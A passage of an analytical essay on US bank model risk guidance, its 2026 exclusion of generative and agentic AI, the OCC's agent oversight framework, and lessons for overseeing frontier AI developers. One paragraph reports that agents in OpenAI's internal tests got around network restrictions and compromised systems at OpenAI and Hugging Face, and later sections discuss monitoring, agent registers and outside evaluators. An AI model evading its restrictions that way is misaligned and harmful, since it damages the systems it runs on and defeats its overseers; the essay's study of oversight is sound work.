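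Charles River Associates warns that a bank below the $30 billion line could still be in scope if it relies heavily on vendors' models for credit decisions, deposit pricing or money-laundering controls. Comparing banks just above and just below the line could eventually show how the guidance affects adoption, although few US banks are close to that size.

### How much protection does the disclaimer give?

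The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists the disclaimer about supervisory criticism among the main changes. It is a smaller change than it seems, because the OCC had already committed in 2021 not to criticise banks for non-compliance with guidance. In a footnote, the agencies also reserve the right to act on violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model risk". The disclaimer would not have protected the bank in Tarullo's hypothetical case, because examiners downgraded that bank without citing the guidance.

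An article in Bank Director advises banks that choose not to validate a low-materiality model to document why, since regulators will otherwise probably recommend validation. It also says that most systems for detecting money laundering still qualify as models despite the narrower definition. This is compatible with Stout's view that basic alert thresholds may fall outside the definition, but a bank that combines fixed rules with statistical scores will have to decide where the rules end and the scoring begins.

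The change in the definition of model risk has received less attention. In its 2011 letter, the Federal Reserve asked banks to manage adverse consequences, "including financial loss". The new text limits model risk to adverse financial consequences. If a lending model gives declined applicants misleading reasons and none of them complains, the bank may lose no money, so the problem fits the old definition better than the new one. Consumer law still forbids it, but a validator may find it harder to argue that the problem belongs in a model risk report.

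### The footnote on generative and agentic AI

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI in a footnote to the definition of a model, giving as their only reason that such systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". In the same footnote, they wrote that banks should use their own risk management to determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. They therefore still expect banks to govern generative AI, but they do not explain how.

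Excluding generative AI makes sense if the agencies feared that detailed expectations would soon be out of date. The consulting firm Protiviti (2026) adds that the risks of these systems go beyond traditional model risk, so neither the 2011 nor the 2026 text would have dealt with all of them. For example, an agent that can send payments needs limits on its access as well as tests of its accuracy. But banks understand generative AI less well than their other technologies, and the exclusion leaves them with less specific guidance for it.

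The boundary is awkward in practice because the footnote does not define either kind of AI. Suppose a language model reads applicants' bank statements and records their income, and a boosted-tree model uses that income to predict default. The guidance covers the tree model but not the language model. If the language model reads a one-off insurance payment of $12,000 as salary, the applicant's monthly income appears $1,000 too high, and the tree model may approve a loan it should have declined. A competent validator would check the quality of the tree model's inputs and probably find the problem, so the language model would still get some scrutiny. If the same language model only helped a loan officer write a summary, the guidance would not require any validation.

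Commentators disagreed about how dangerous the gap was. RealClearMarkets' *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (2026) objected that regulators had removed the technology from the rulebook just as banks were building it into lending and trading. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argued that banks still had to deal with the risks. The footnote supports Stanley's reading, although a general duty to choose suitable controls gives banks little guidance on which controls are suitable.

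In its April bulletin, the OCC promised that the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future". The request would cover model risk management generally and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic systems. In May, the law firm Orrick (2026) still described the request as planned. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December, more than seven months after the bulletin.

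### Examiners asked anyway

By June, without waiting for those answers, examiners were asking banks about AI in routine examinations, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people who said regulators were increasing their efforts to contain AI risks.

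Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argued that examiners had suitable tools even though the federal guidance stopped short of AI rules. State attorneys general wanted more, and asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). Citing the risks from AI, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat called on regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*).

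On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing AI and announced it in a bulletin called *Super Intelligence* (2026). A presidential order had introduced that term as the administration's name for AI, and the OCC uses it for everything that federal law already called artificial intelligence. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance still covers other kinds of AI. The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

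The framework has sixteen components in six groups: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. A model validator will know many of them, such as a defined purpose, testing, documentation, monitoring and independent challenge. Others deal with agents, which are systems that can act. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may record who or what can start an agent, which data and systems it can reach, and when someone should review or suspend it. For more consequential uses, the bank may also test how it would detect a failure, stop the agent and carry on without it.

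The OCC's central principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible damage increases. Suppose a bank lets one agent refund fees of up to $50. The agent handles 2,000 requests a day and gets 1% of them wrong, so the bank loses at most $1,000 a day. Another agent sends 20 wire transfers a day, averaging $500,000 each, with the same error rate. It sends a wrong transfer about once every five days, and the bank may never recover the money.

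A bank could reasonably let the refund agent run while staff watch and intervene when necessary, which the OCC calls "human-on-the-loop" control. The transfer agent needs "human-in-the-loop" control, where a person approves each action beforehand. The technology behind the agents matters less than what they can do. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

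This fits poorly with the April guidance, which excludes simple rule-based software from the definition of a model and treats complexity as a source of risk. A bank might leave the simple payment agent in the OCC's example out of its model inventory, yet examiners could give the agent more attention than they give most of the models in that inventory. Banks will probably need a second inventory or a broader one.

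According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC also says that some model risk principles "may be instructive" for the excluded systems, and that a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to systems that change often, give varying answers or depend on a vendor. This is much looser than the 2011 guidance. It may suit a writing assistant, but it leaves a bank nearly as uncertain as the footnote did about how to treat a vendor's system that influences loan decisions.

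The OCC says that the framework sets no expectations for banks and that they need not use it to assess themselves (Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) quotes no exception to this). Banks will very likely use it anyway. Morrison Foerster advises that it gives insight into what examiners may consider, and Parrillo's interviews suggest that banks rarely ignore such hints. The framework applies only to the OCC's own examinations, so it is a less direct guide for banks under the Federal Reserve or the FDIC.

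### What banks did with generative AI

Most large banks had already found ways to avoid validating their most common generative tools. *The do-it-all machine* (Xiao, 2026), published four days before the rewrite, examined the risks of systems that can do many jobs at once. Of the 13 banks that Risk.net surveyed for the article, only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated language models by default. The others, including Citi and JP Morgan, decided whether to validate them based on the risk.

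A later Risk.net commentary, *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, reports that most banks classified Microsoft Copilot, an assistant based on OpenAI's technology, as a productivity tool rather than a model. It therefore did not need validation before employees could use it, and the banks introduced it at record speed. The head of AI at one large global bank told Risk.net that "you cannot validate a foundation model" and that the bank did not try.

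These accounts are hard to reconcile with the claim that the guidance generally slowed the adoption of generative AI. A bank that skipped validation for Copilot did not lose nine months to that process. The Bank Policy Institute may have had other tools in mind, such as systems that help to detect fraud or answer customers, and some banks may have spent months deciding what counted as a model. Most of the 13 banks are also large, with lawyers and risk managers who could defend a generous reading of the definition. A smaller bank might have read the same text more cautiously.

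A bank can still validate a generative AI system by testing it on the task the bank uses it for. Suppose a bank wants a language model to summarise customers' complaints. Validators cannot check every answer it might give, but they can compare 500 summaries with the original complaints and count how many leave out an important fact or invent one. They can also run the same complaints several times to measure how much the summaries vary. These tests give little evidence of whether the model can draft a loan contract, so the bank would have to test that separately. Even brief tests become expensive across hundreds or thousands of applications, but that is a better reason to rank uses by risk than to abandon validation.

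Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, proposed something similar in a paper published three weeks before the rewrite. He recommended that banks classify both the generative system and the applications built on it as models, and validate them before use. He agreed that foundation models are difficult to validate in the traditional sense. Validation would identify risks such as invented answers and opacity, and the bank would also rely on other controls, especially human review and a library of approved prompts. Sharma based the recommendation on tests whose results he kept confidential, so other banks cannot judge how much the validation improved.

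The April change therefore made a larger legal difference to Bank of America and Goldman Sachs than to most of the other 11 banks, which could already keep low-risk tools out of the process. Risk.net's commentary advised banks against using the exclusion as a reason to stop validating. It predicted that regulators would eventually write separate guidance for generative AI and would probably base it on what the more careful banks were doing, as they had with the 2011 guidance.

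Model risk teams had meanwhile begun to work on tools that may not count as models. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* describes three waves of work at banks over 15 years, first on regulatory models, then on models used in management, and finally on machine learning and language models, including uses outside the traditional definition of a model. If that description is accurate, the people who validated credit models will also review many generative systems, whatever the guidance covers, though possibly under a different policy.

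### Relief from a cost, or loss of certainty?

Supporters of the rewrite can read it as an admission that the old guidance was too burdensome. The agencies cited fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback, and nearly every change reduces the work banks must do on less important models. The OCC had conceded six months earlier that some small banks were validating their models far more often than necessary. The American Bankers Association said the new guidance created room for responsible innovation, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

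The agencies never said that the 2011 guidance had slowed adoption, and they published no estimate of its cost. They kept machine learning within scope and retained effective challenge, monitoring and validation, usually before first use. They also gave novelty, not cost, as the reason for excluding generative AI. A deregulatory administration might have supported the same changes even if the old guidance had barely slowed adoption. The rewrite is decent evidence that supervisors thought the old text demanded too much for low-risk models, but we can infer little from it about how many lending models the old text prevented.

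Critics worry that banks have lost guidance they needed. The commentary in American Banker objects that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it, while examiners will still ask questions. It agrees that applying the old guidance rigidly to language models caused uncertainty and slowed careful deployment, and it considers removing that friction sound. A bank could at least show an examiner that it had followed the 2011 guidance, but if it designs its own controls for a generative system, it may learn whether they were adequate only after something goes wrong.

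The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* argues for clear rules in general under the heading "Regulatory Clarity Unlocks Innovation. Ambiguity Kills It." The association wants to adapt model risk management to systems that change continuously, act on their own and depend on outside suppliers. Its example of helpful clarity is the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which set rules for electronic payments and, in the association's view, helped the public accept them. The comparison is limited because the Act legally protects customers against errors and theft, whereas model risk guidance mainly covers how a bank checks its own work.

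The old guidance also left banks less certain than this argument implies. It set no numerical thresholds, and the trade groups complained that examiners applied it inconsistently. It also did not settle which generative AI tools counted as models. The exclusion answered that question, so banks that had classified their assistants as productivity tools no longer need to defend the label. Banks face more doubt about powerful uses, such as agents that move money or help decide on loans, because they can expect hard questions about them but have no agreed standard for answering.

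The British experience makes it less likely that applying model risk rules to generative AI would stop banks from using it. The PRA's broader definition of a model covers many language models, yet more than half of the systems that UK firms reported in 2026 were generative. However, the PRA's principles do not apply to many of those firms, and the figures cannot show whether the principles delayed the few uses that matter most.

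A better test would compare American banks that treated language models differently before April. Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated them by default, so the exclusion allowed them to skip a step they had been taking. At a bank that already exempted its writing assistants, the exclusion changed little for those tools. If validation had been a serious obstacle, the banks that validated by default should now speed up their introduction of generative tools relative to the others. If cautious banks depended on the old framework, they might keep validating voluntarily or postpone their more ambitious projects until supervisors give more guidance.

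Two banks are far too few for this comparison. Eight months is also a short time, and the technology has improved quickly over that period. Researchers would need to know how several dozen banks classified their generative tools before April, and when each bank first used each tool for a particular task. The agencies could ask for those dates in their promised request for information.

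## What controlled studies of similar rules have found

No published study appears to have isolated the effect of model risk guidance on banks' use of machine learning. The closest evidence comes from economists who studied other rules or kinds of supervision that applied to some firms and not others. They found that compliance spending can lead firms to invest in further technology, and that supervisors can change banks' spending without a new law. They measured spending on business software and cybersecurity, so their results don't show whether the 2011 guidance sped up or slowed banks' adoption of machine learning.

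### Why the direct test is missing

A direct test needs a dated record of each bank's use of machine learning, and researchers have only partial records. *The Innovation Tax* follows 809 US bank holding companies by quarter, but its data start in 2018, after the FDIC had adopted the guidance. McLemore and Mihov (2025), in *AI and Operational Losses*, use employees' résumés to calculate the share of each bank's staff with AI skills. Their sample is 36 very large banking groups, while the FDIC's decision affected much smaller banks. Researchers have therefore not yet tested the guidance's effect by using the different dates at which it covered US banks.

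Supervisors could supply the missing data, but most don't collect it. In a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey of central banks and regulators, only 24% said they gathered information on AI adoption in the industry, according to PYMNTS. Another 43% had no plans to start within two years.

Without such data, commentators compare AI adoption before and after a regulatory shift. Bloomberg Law's *Bank AI Adoption Up Thanks to Quick Regulatory Shift* (2025) attributes the rise in banks' adoption to a friendlier attitude in Washington, although it also says that regulators had taken few concrete steps on banks and AI. Better AI models became available to every industry in the same months, which could also explain the rise.

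### Broker-dealers and the 2014 rule

The most useful comparison comes from US broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for themselves and their customers. About 5% of them are "carrying" firms, which hold customers' money and securities. The rest pass those assets to another firm. After the carrying firm MF Global failed, the Securities and Exchange Commission amended its reporting rule to make managers of carrying firms state that the firms' internal controls would prevent or quickly detect breaches of the rules on capital and on keeping customers' assets separate. The requirement applied to financial years ending in June 2014 or later.

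Charoenwong, Kowaleski and colleagues, in *RegTech*, compared carrying firms with the others from 2010 to 2017. For each outcome $y$ at firm $i$ in year $t$, they estimated

$$y_{it}=\alpha_i+\alpha_{d,t}+\beta\,(\text{Post}_t\times\text{Carrying}_i)+\Gamma'X_{i,t-1}+\varepsilon_{it}$$

The term $\alpha_i$ removes permanent differences between firms, and $\alpha_{d,t}$ removes anything that affected every firm in regulatory district $d$ in year $t$. $X$ contains the previous year's size, staff experience and similar characteristics. The coefficient $\beta$ is the extra change at carrying firms after the rule took effect.

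| Outcome | Extra change at carrying firms |
|---|---|
| First purchase of resource-planning software | Up 16 percentage points |
| Number of servers | Up about 19% |
| IT budget | Up 24% |
| Yearly profit as a share of capital before the rule | Down 14 percentage points, about a third of the earlier average |
| Adding customer-relationship tools to the website in a given year | Up 11 percentage points |
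| Receiving any customer complaint in a year | Down 4.4 percentage points |

Carrying firms are much larger than the others, which could have distorted the results. But the two groups had followed similar trends before the rule. Matching firms on size and business gave similar estimates for software purchases, as did using US banks as the comparison group.

The firms' first purchases were for compliance. Resource-planning software brings a firm's accounts, reporting and operations into one system, which makes it easier to prove at any moment that the firm holds enough capital. The firms also bought customer tools, which the rule did not require. Charoenwong and colleagues explain these purchases as a by-product of spending the firms had already been forced to make.

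Suppose the core system costs $500,000, and a customer tool that depends on it costs $100,000 and would bring in $300,000. A firm without the system won't spend $600,000 to bring in $300,000. Once a rule forces it to buy the system, adding the tool brings a net gain of $200,000. The firm is still $300,000 worse off than before the rule, but it would have been $500,000 worse off if it had bought only the system.

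The 2011 guidance could have helped machine learning in the same way, since a bank that had already paid for clean data and a validation team needed less money to try boosted trees. But each new model at a bank needed its own validation, whereas the 2014 rule placed no new condition on the customer tools. If the tool in the example needed a $250,000 review, its total cost would be $350,000, and the firm would not adopt it.

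So the broker-dealer result fits lightly reviewed uses of machine learning, such as marketing and document sorting, better than it fits lending. The extra tools that carrying firms bought were of that lighter kind too. (As a check, Charoenwong and colleagues looked at payroll and job-applicant software, which has little to do with customers, and found no difference between the groups.)

### Fewer complaints, fewer firms

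Complaints fell even though most concern unsuitable advice or misleading sales talk, which the 2014 rule did not address. Charoenwong and colleagues think the new software made it easier for firms to monitor their employees. Closer attention from auditors and regulators could also explain the fall. If auditors were responsible, complaints about theft and fraud should have fallen most, since those are the problems auditors are most likely to notice, but only other complaints fell. The researchers concede that attention is hard to measure and may still have played some part.

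Smaller firms' IT budgets rose by 29%, and the increase was more than ten times the damages they avoided through fewer complaints. At the largest tenth of firms, IT budgets rose by a statistically insignificant 4%. Profits fell sharply at the smaller firms but barely changed at the largest.

Larger firms grew after the rule took effect in 2014. Those that already had good technology became roughly twice as likely to buy another firm in a given year, while small firms showed no such increase. Employees also moved more often from non-carrying to carrying firms.

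Economists measure market concentration by adding up the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A market with five equal firms scores 2,000, and one with four scores 2,500. Concentration among carrying firms rose by about 290 points in counties where they employed a large part of the industry's staff, relative to other counties, which is a little over half the difference between five equal firms and four. Concentration among firms outside the rule did not rise comparably.

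This study is the strongest evidence that a fixed compliance cost can favour large financial firms, since the figures on banks are only suggestive. It records what firms bought and earned rather than what they said they would do. But the SEC's rule was binding and practically required firms to invest in data systems. The 2011 guidance was looser, so any similar effect on small banks was probably weaker. The study also did not measure machine learning, and a firm can buy a lot of software without using machine learning.

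### What managers said they would do

In *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) directly tested how regulation affects plans to adopt AI, but they did not measure actual adoption. They recruited managers through an online survey company in August 2019. After they excluded non-managers, people at businesses with fewer than 50 employees and those who answered carelessly, the sample was 1,245 managers in healthcare, retail and transport, with none in banking.

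The researchers assigned each manager at random to one of five short texts. The control text mentioned bias, safety, privacy and explainability but no regulation. The other four described:

- a proposed general law, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, under which firms would disclose how they built their AI and what harm it might do
- the approach of the agency that regulates the manager's own industry
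- existing law on negligence, employment and civil rights, which already applied to AI
- California's new data privacy law

Managers then said how many business processes they would adopt AI in during the following year, from none to ten or more. The average was 3.4. Reading about the general law lowered it by 0.55, or 16%. The reminder of existing law lowered it slightly more, though the difference could be due to chance. The privacy text also lowered it once the researchers adjusted for differences between managers and firms.

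The agency text had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues conclude that firms mind regulation less when it is specific to their industry. They may be right, which would be encouraging for model risk guidance, since it came from banks' own supervisors. But two effects may not reliably differ just because only one is statistically significant. The agency texts also differed in tone. Managers in transport read that their regulator wanted to remove barriers to innovation, so their text did not really test the effect of strict supervision.

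The existing-law text best matches a bank's situation under the 2011 guidance. It announced no new rules, so reading it did not change managers' legal duties, yet planned adoption still fell. This supports the idea that uncertainty about how old rules apply to new technology can deter firms from adopting it. However, part of the effect among retailers and hospitals may have come from surprise, whereas bank managers already knew that model risk guidance existed.

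The fall was concentrated in firms with revenue below $10 million. Managers didn't plan to spend significantly less on AI overall, but after reading about the general law they moved about three percentage points of the AI budget into developing a strategy, mostly from staff training and buying vendors' packages. A bank that writes an AI policy before it buys anything is doing much the same.

*Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022), the published version of the experiment, also reports a trade-off: managers who read about regulation expressed more concern about AI's risks but intended to adopt less AI. All four regulatory texts led managers to attach more importance to safety, and the agency text also raised their concern about bias and transparency.

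### From plans to behaviour

The researchers' Brookings summary, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, states that they measured managers' intentions, not their behaviour. Managers faced no consequences for their answers to the seven-minute survey, and no one checked a year later which firms had adopted AI.

Such plans also change easily. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026) showed videos to 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain. A video about AI displacing workers lowered viewers' intended adoption and advocacy of AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, a large effect for a video that contained no new information about the law. Some of the response to the regulation texts may likewise have been a reaction to discouraging news. The control text in the 2019 experiment reduces this problem because it also raised several worries.

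*Beliefs about Bots* (2025), an experiment with employers in Germany, reports that information about automation raised the share planning to adopt AI by 9.4 percentage points. The information did not change their hiring plans or the number of vacancies they posted over the next four months, so their hiring was consistent with their plans. The researchers did not observe whether the employers went on to adopt AI.

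The 16% figure is therefore evidence that regulation can discourage managers, particularly in small firms, but it is a poor estimate of how much machine learning banks gave up.

### Supervisory pressure without a new law

*Disciplining digital risk* (Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) found that supervisors can change banks' behaviour through scrutiny alone, which is relevant here because the 2011 guidance was not binding. In March 2023 the ECB announced that it would test how well banks could recover from a cyberattack. All 109 banks under its direct supervision answered a 395-item questionnaire. Supervisors examined 28 of the banks more closely and required them to show that they could restore critical systems from backups.

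The ECB did not publish individual banks' results and said the test would not directly change capital guidance. But the findings went into each bank's annual supervisory review, which can lead to higher capital requirements. American supervisors could use their ratings of banks in a similar way.

Abidi and colleagues identified "laggard" banks, which had spent less on cybersecurity than their characteristics predicted. After the announcement, these banks raised their spending by about 80% relative to the others. If the other banks had increased theirs by 10%, for example, the laggards would have nearly doubled theirs. The increase was larger among laggards under the closer examination.

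Banks with unusually low spending in one period may catch up anyway, which would exaggerate the effect. In a 2025 draft, Abidi and colleagues reported no such jump when they tested other dates. The same draft put the increase at 34%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

This spending makes it hard to dismiss the 2011 guidance as mere advice. But the ECB wanted more cybersecurity and got it, whereas the US agencies stated no preference for more or less machine learning. They wanted better-checked models, so the obvious prediction from the cyber test is that banks spent more on validation.

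Research on American stress tests, in which large banks estimate their losses in a hypothetical recession, supports the same conclusion. Schneider, Strahan and Yang, in *Bank Stress Testing, Human Capital Investment and Risk Management*, found that banks sought more highly skilled stress-testing staff before a test and after doing badly in one. Banks that did so went on to have lower exposure to market-wide risk, but also lower profits. According to American Banker's *Risk management labor costs weigh on stress-tested banks*, demand for risk management jobs grew by nearly 600% between 2010 and 2019. That figure covers all growth in the decade after a financial crisis, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the tests.

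People hired to build and check stress-test models have many of the skills needed to validate machine learning. The study therefore supports the claim that supervision builds relevant skills, but it doesn't test whether those skills make adoption easier. It doesn't show whether these employees' banks later used machine learning, or whether the employees mostly rejected proposals to use it.

Scrutiny can also make banks cut back on an activity. *The disciplining effect of bank supervision* (2025), a study of Brazil, found that banks tightened credit after closer supervisory attention, and attributes this to moral suasion, or informal pressure. If informal pressure can reduce lending, a core source of bank income, it could also have kept some banks from trying a new kind of credit model.

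### Would more adoption have been better?

McLemore and Mihov matched their measure of AI staffing to confidential reports of banks' operational losses, which include fraud, system failures and legal claims by customers. A bank with one standard deviation more AI staff had 24% higher losses per dollar of assets, or about $12 million more a quarter for the median bank in the sample. This is a reason not to assume that every delayed AI project is harmful.

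Because troubled banks might hire more AI specialists, McLemore and Mihov used the fact that some banks had long recruited from universities that later trained many AI graduates. Those banks could find AI staff more easily for reasons unrelated to their losses. The link between AI staff and higher operational losses held. However, this result covers only operational losses, and AI may have earned the same banks more than it cost them.

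McLemore and Mihov found that the extra losses were greater at banks with weaker risk management. They did not test the 2011 guidance, and banks with weak controls may differ in other ways. But if the guidance kept those banks from using AI until they had improved their controls, it both lowered adoption and prevented losses.

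## What the banking record implies for frontier AI oversight

The companies that build the most capable AI models are adopting checks much like a bank's. On 29 September 2026, six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Earlier that month, Amodei (2026) had cited bank supervision in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as a precedent for letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the six. If banks kept adopting machine learning under model risk rules, that would be useful but limited evidence that frontier developers could work under similar rules.

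### The rules at the end of 2026

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and after release. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent board committee should receive reports from all three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) names the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (listed as SpaceX in later reports).

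On 3 December the White House added deadlines, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce how they will implement the controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before an auditor had checked anything.

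Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation. The 2011 guidance lacked the force of law too, but examiners could visit a bank and compare its practices with the text. The accord has no government examiners to check compliance.

Some binding rules also exist. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, disclose how they assessed the risks of new models, and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar aims and is due to take effect in January 2027. It assigns oversight of developers to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises New York's banks. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had helped pass both laws, along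 with one in Illinois.

The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but it helps developers meet mandatory duties under the AI Act. The Commission's power to enforce those duties was due to begin in August 2026. None of these laws requires a developer to get a government's permission before releasing a model.

### The argument from banking

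The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Model risk governance did not stop banks from adopting machine learning.
2. Oversight of frontier AI resembles that governance.
3. So oversight need not stop frontier AI from advancing.

The argument that safety and supervision build trust is common. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said at the signing that "safety is how trust is earned". *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls frontier AI, says that banks "did not collapse under the weight of supervision" and became institutions that people trust with their money.

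The first premise is true as worded, because banks use far more machine learning than they did in 2011. But it would still be true if the guidance had delayed adoption by five years. Banks used machine learning least where the rules were strictest, as in European capital models that need prior approval, and most where review was light or outcomes came quickly. The record is therefore good evidence that banks can adopt machine learning under flexible governance, but poor evidence that such governance does little to slow adoption.

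Under strict review, a bank that found lending models hard to validate could also use machine learning in marketing instead, where mistakes do less damage. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to keep a powerful model unreleased and use it inside the company, for instance to help build the next one. Rules that apply mainly at release could push developers towards that use, which may well be riskier. Amodei's main reason for wanting to slow down is that AI is increasingly good at building its own successors.

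A developer also loses more from delay than a bank does. A bank that waits a month for its validators keeps lending with its old model. If it expects to use the new one for three years, it loses 1/36 of the benefit. A developer whose model stays ahead of its rivals for six months would lose 1/6 from the same delay. That loss mostly disappears if every developer has to wait, because the rivals' next models arrive a month later too. This is one reason Amodei wants companies and governments to coordinate rather than leave each developer to slow down alone.

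Another weakness of the conclusion is that some supporters of oversight want it to slow AI down. Amodei proposes "pacing", which means that developers take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm it, without halting training. The banking record can reassure people who fear that oversight will cripple the industry, but it should worry those who want pacing, since governance that had little visible effect on banks' adoption of machine learning might not slow AI developers either.

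### How close is the resemblance?

The second premise is easier to judge one element at a time.

| Element | US banks under the 2011 guidance | Frontier developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A list of all models, with owners, limits and validation dates | Not among the accord's four layers |
| Tiering | Stricter checks for more important and complex models | Mostly one line, between frontier models and the rest |
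| Validation before use | Expected, in proportion to the risk | Company controls before and after release, but no rule that the outside auditor finish first |
| Independent challenge | Validators separate from developers, with board oversight | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee |
| Monitoring | From the first day of use | From training onwards |
| Examiners with access | Government employees who can see any internal document | Outside evaluators whom the company has chosen |

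The resemblance is strongest for independent challenge, at least on paper. The accord goes further than the guidance did on monitoring, and recent events show why. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of both OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Unlike a bank's credit model, which harms nobody during development, a frontier model can do damage before anyone has decided to release it, so a check just before release would come too late.

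That episode also suggests that monitoring fails when nobody understands the signals. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. The engineers had full access to the company's systems, so an outside evaluator would probably have taken at least as long.

Agents make an inventory more important, because an agent can keep running after the person who set it up has changed jobs. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a rough survey, run for a company that sells control tools, in which 82% of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved. They suggest a register that gives each agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date. A bank's model inventory already works in much the same way but lacks the expiry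 date, which would be a sensible addition.

### Evaluators with a desk but no authority

The row on examiners matters most because Amodei's comparison with banking depends on it. In September, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. By mid-October, it had started giving that access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR is to publish the results of its risk assessments.

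METR has shown that it will criticise Anthropic. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that claim. This is different from finding that the risk was high, but it is the kind of criticism a good validator makes. A validator following the 2011 guidance would also ask whether Anthropic changed anything as a result.

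A later case shows how little of an evaluation's evidence the public may see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

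Bank examiners also keep their findings secret, so secrecy alone does not invalidate the comparison. But examiners can still order a bank to fix a problem. METR's main power is publication, and a company that can redact the evidence weakens that power considerably. Anthropic has a good reason for the redactions if the details would speed up its rivals. Giving the evidence to a government body with the power to act would keep those details from rivals and allow someone other than the company to respond.

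*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison with bank supervisors outright, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with ties that close might have to withdraw from an audit. However, most people who understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them come from the same small community, so strict independence rules would leave very few qualified evaluators.

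Rosenbacke and colleagues are more sympathetic. They call Anthropic's plan a good step but list three things that bank supervisors have and embedded evaluators lack. First, a bank cannot stop paying a supervisor who annoys it. Second, a supervisor's responses escalate predictably, from a question to a warning to an order. Third, the supervisor can ultimately act, for example by freezing a product or blocking a dividend.

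Even all three may not be enough. Switzerland's supervisor, FINMA, had broad powers over Credit Suisse. It voiced concerns for years and used many of those powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. The banking record therefore supports giving evaluators authority, but they may not use it in time.

### Who protects the people who object?

Outside evaluators depend on employees who will talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

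The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and it may not matter much for the design of oversight. If OpenAI is right, its staff did not share a clear understanding of what they could tell an evaluator. If the researchers are right, the company punished people for helping one. Either way, the company being evaluated judged the dispute, and other employees saw three colleagues lose their jobs.

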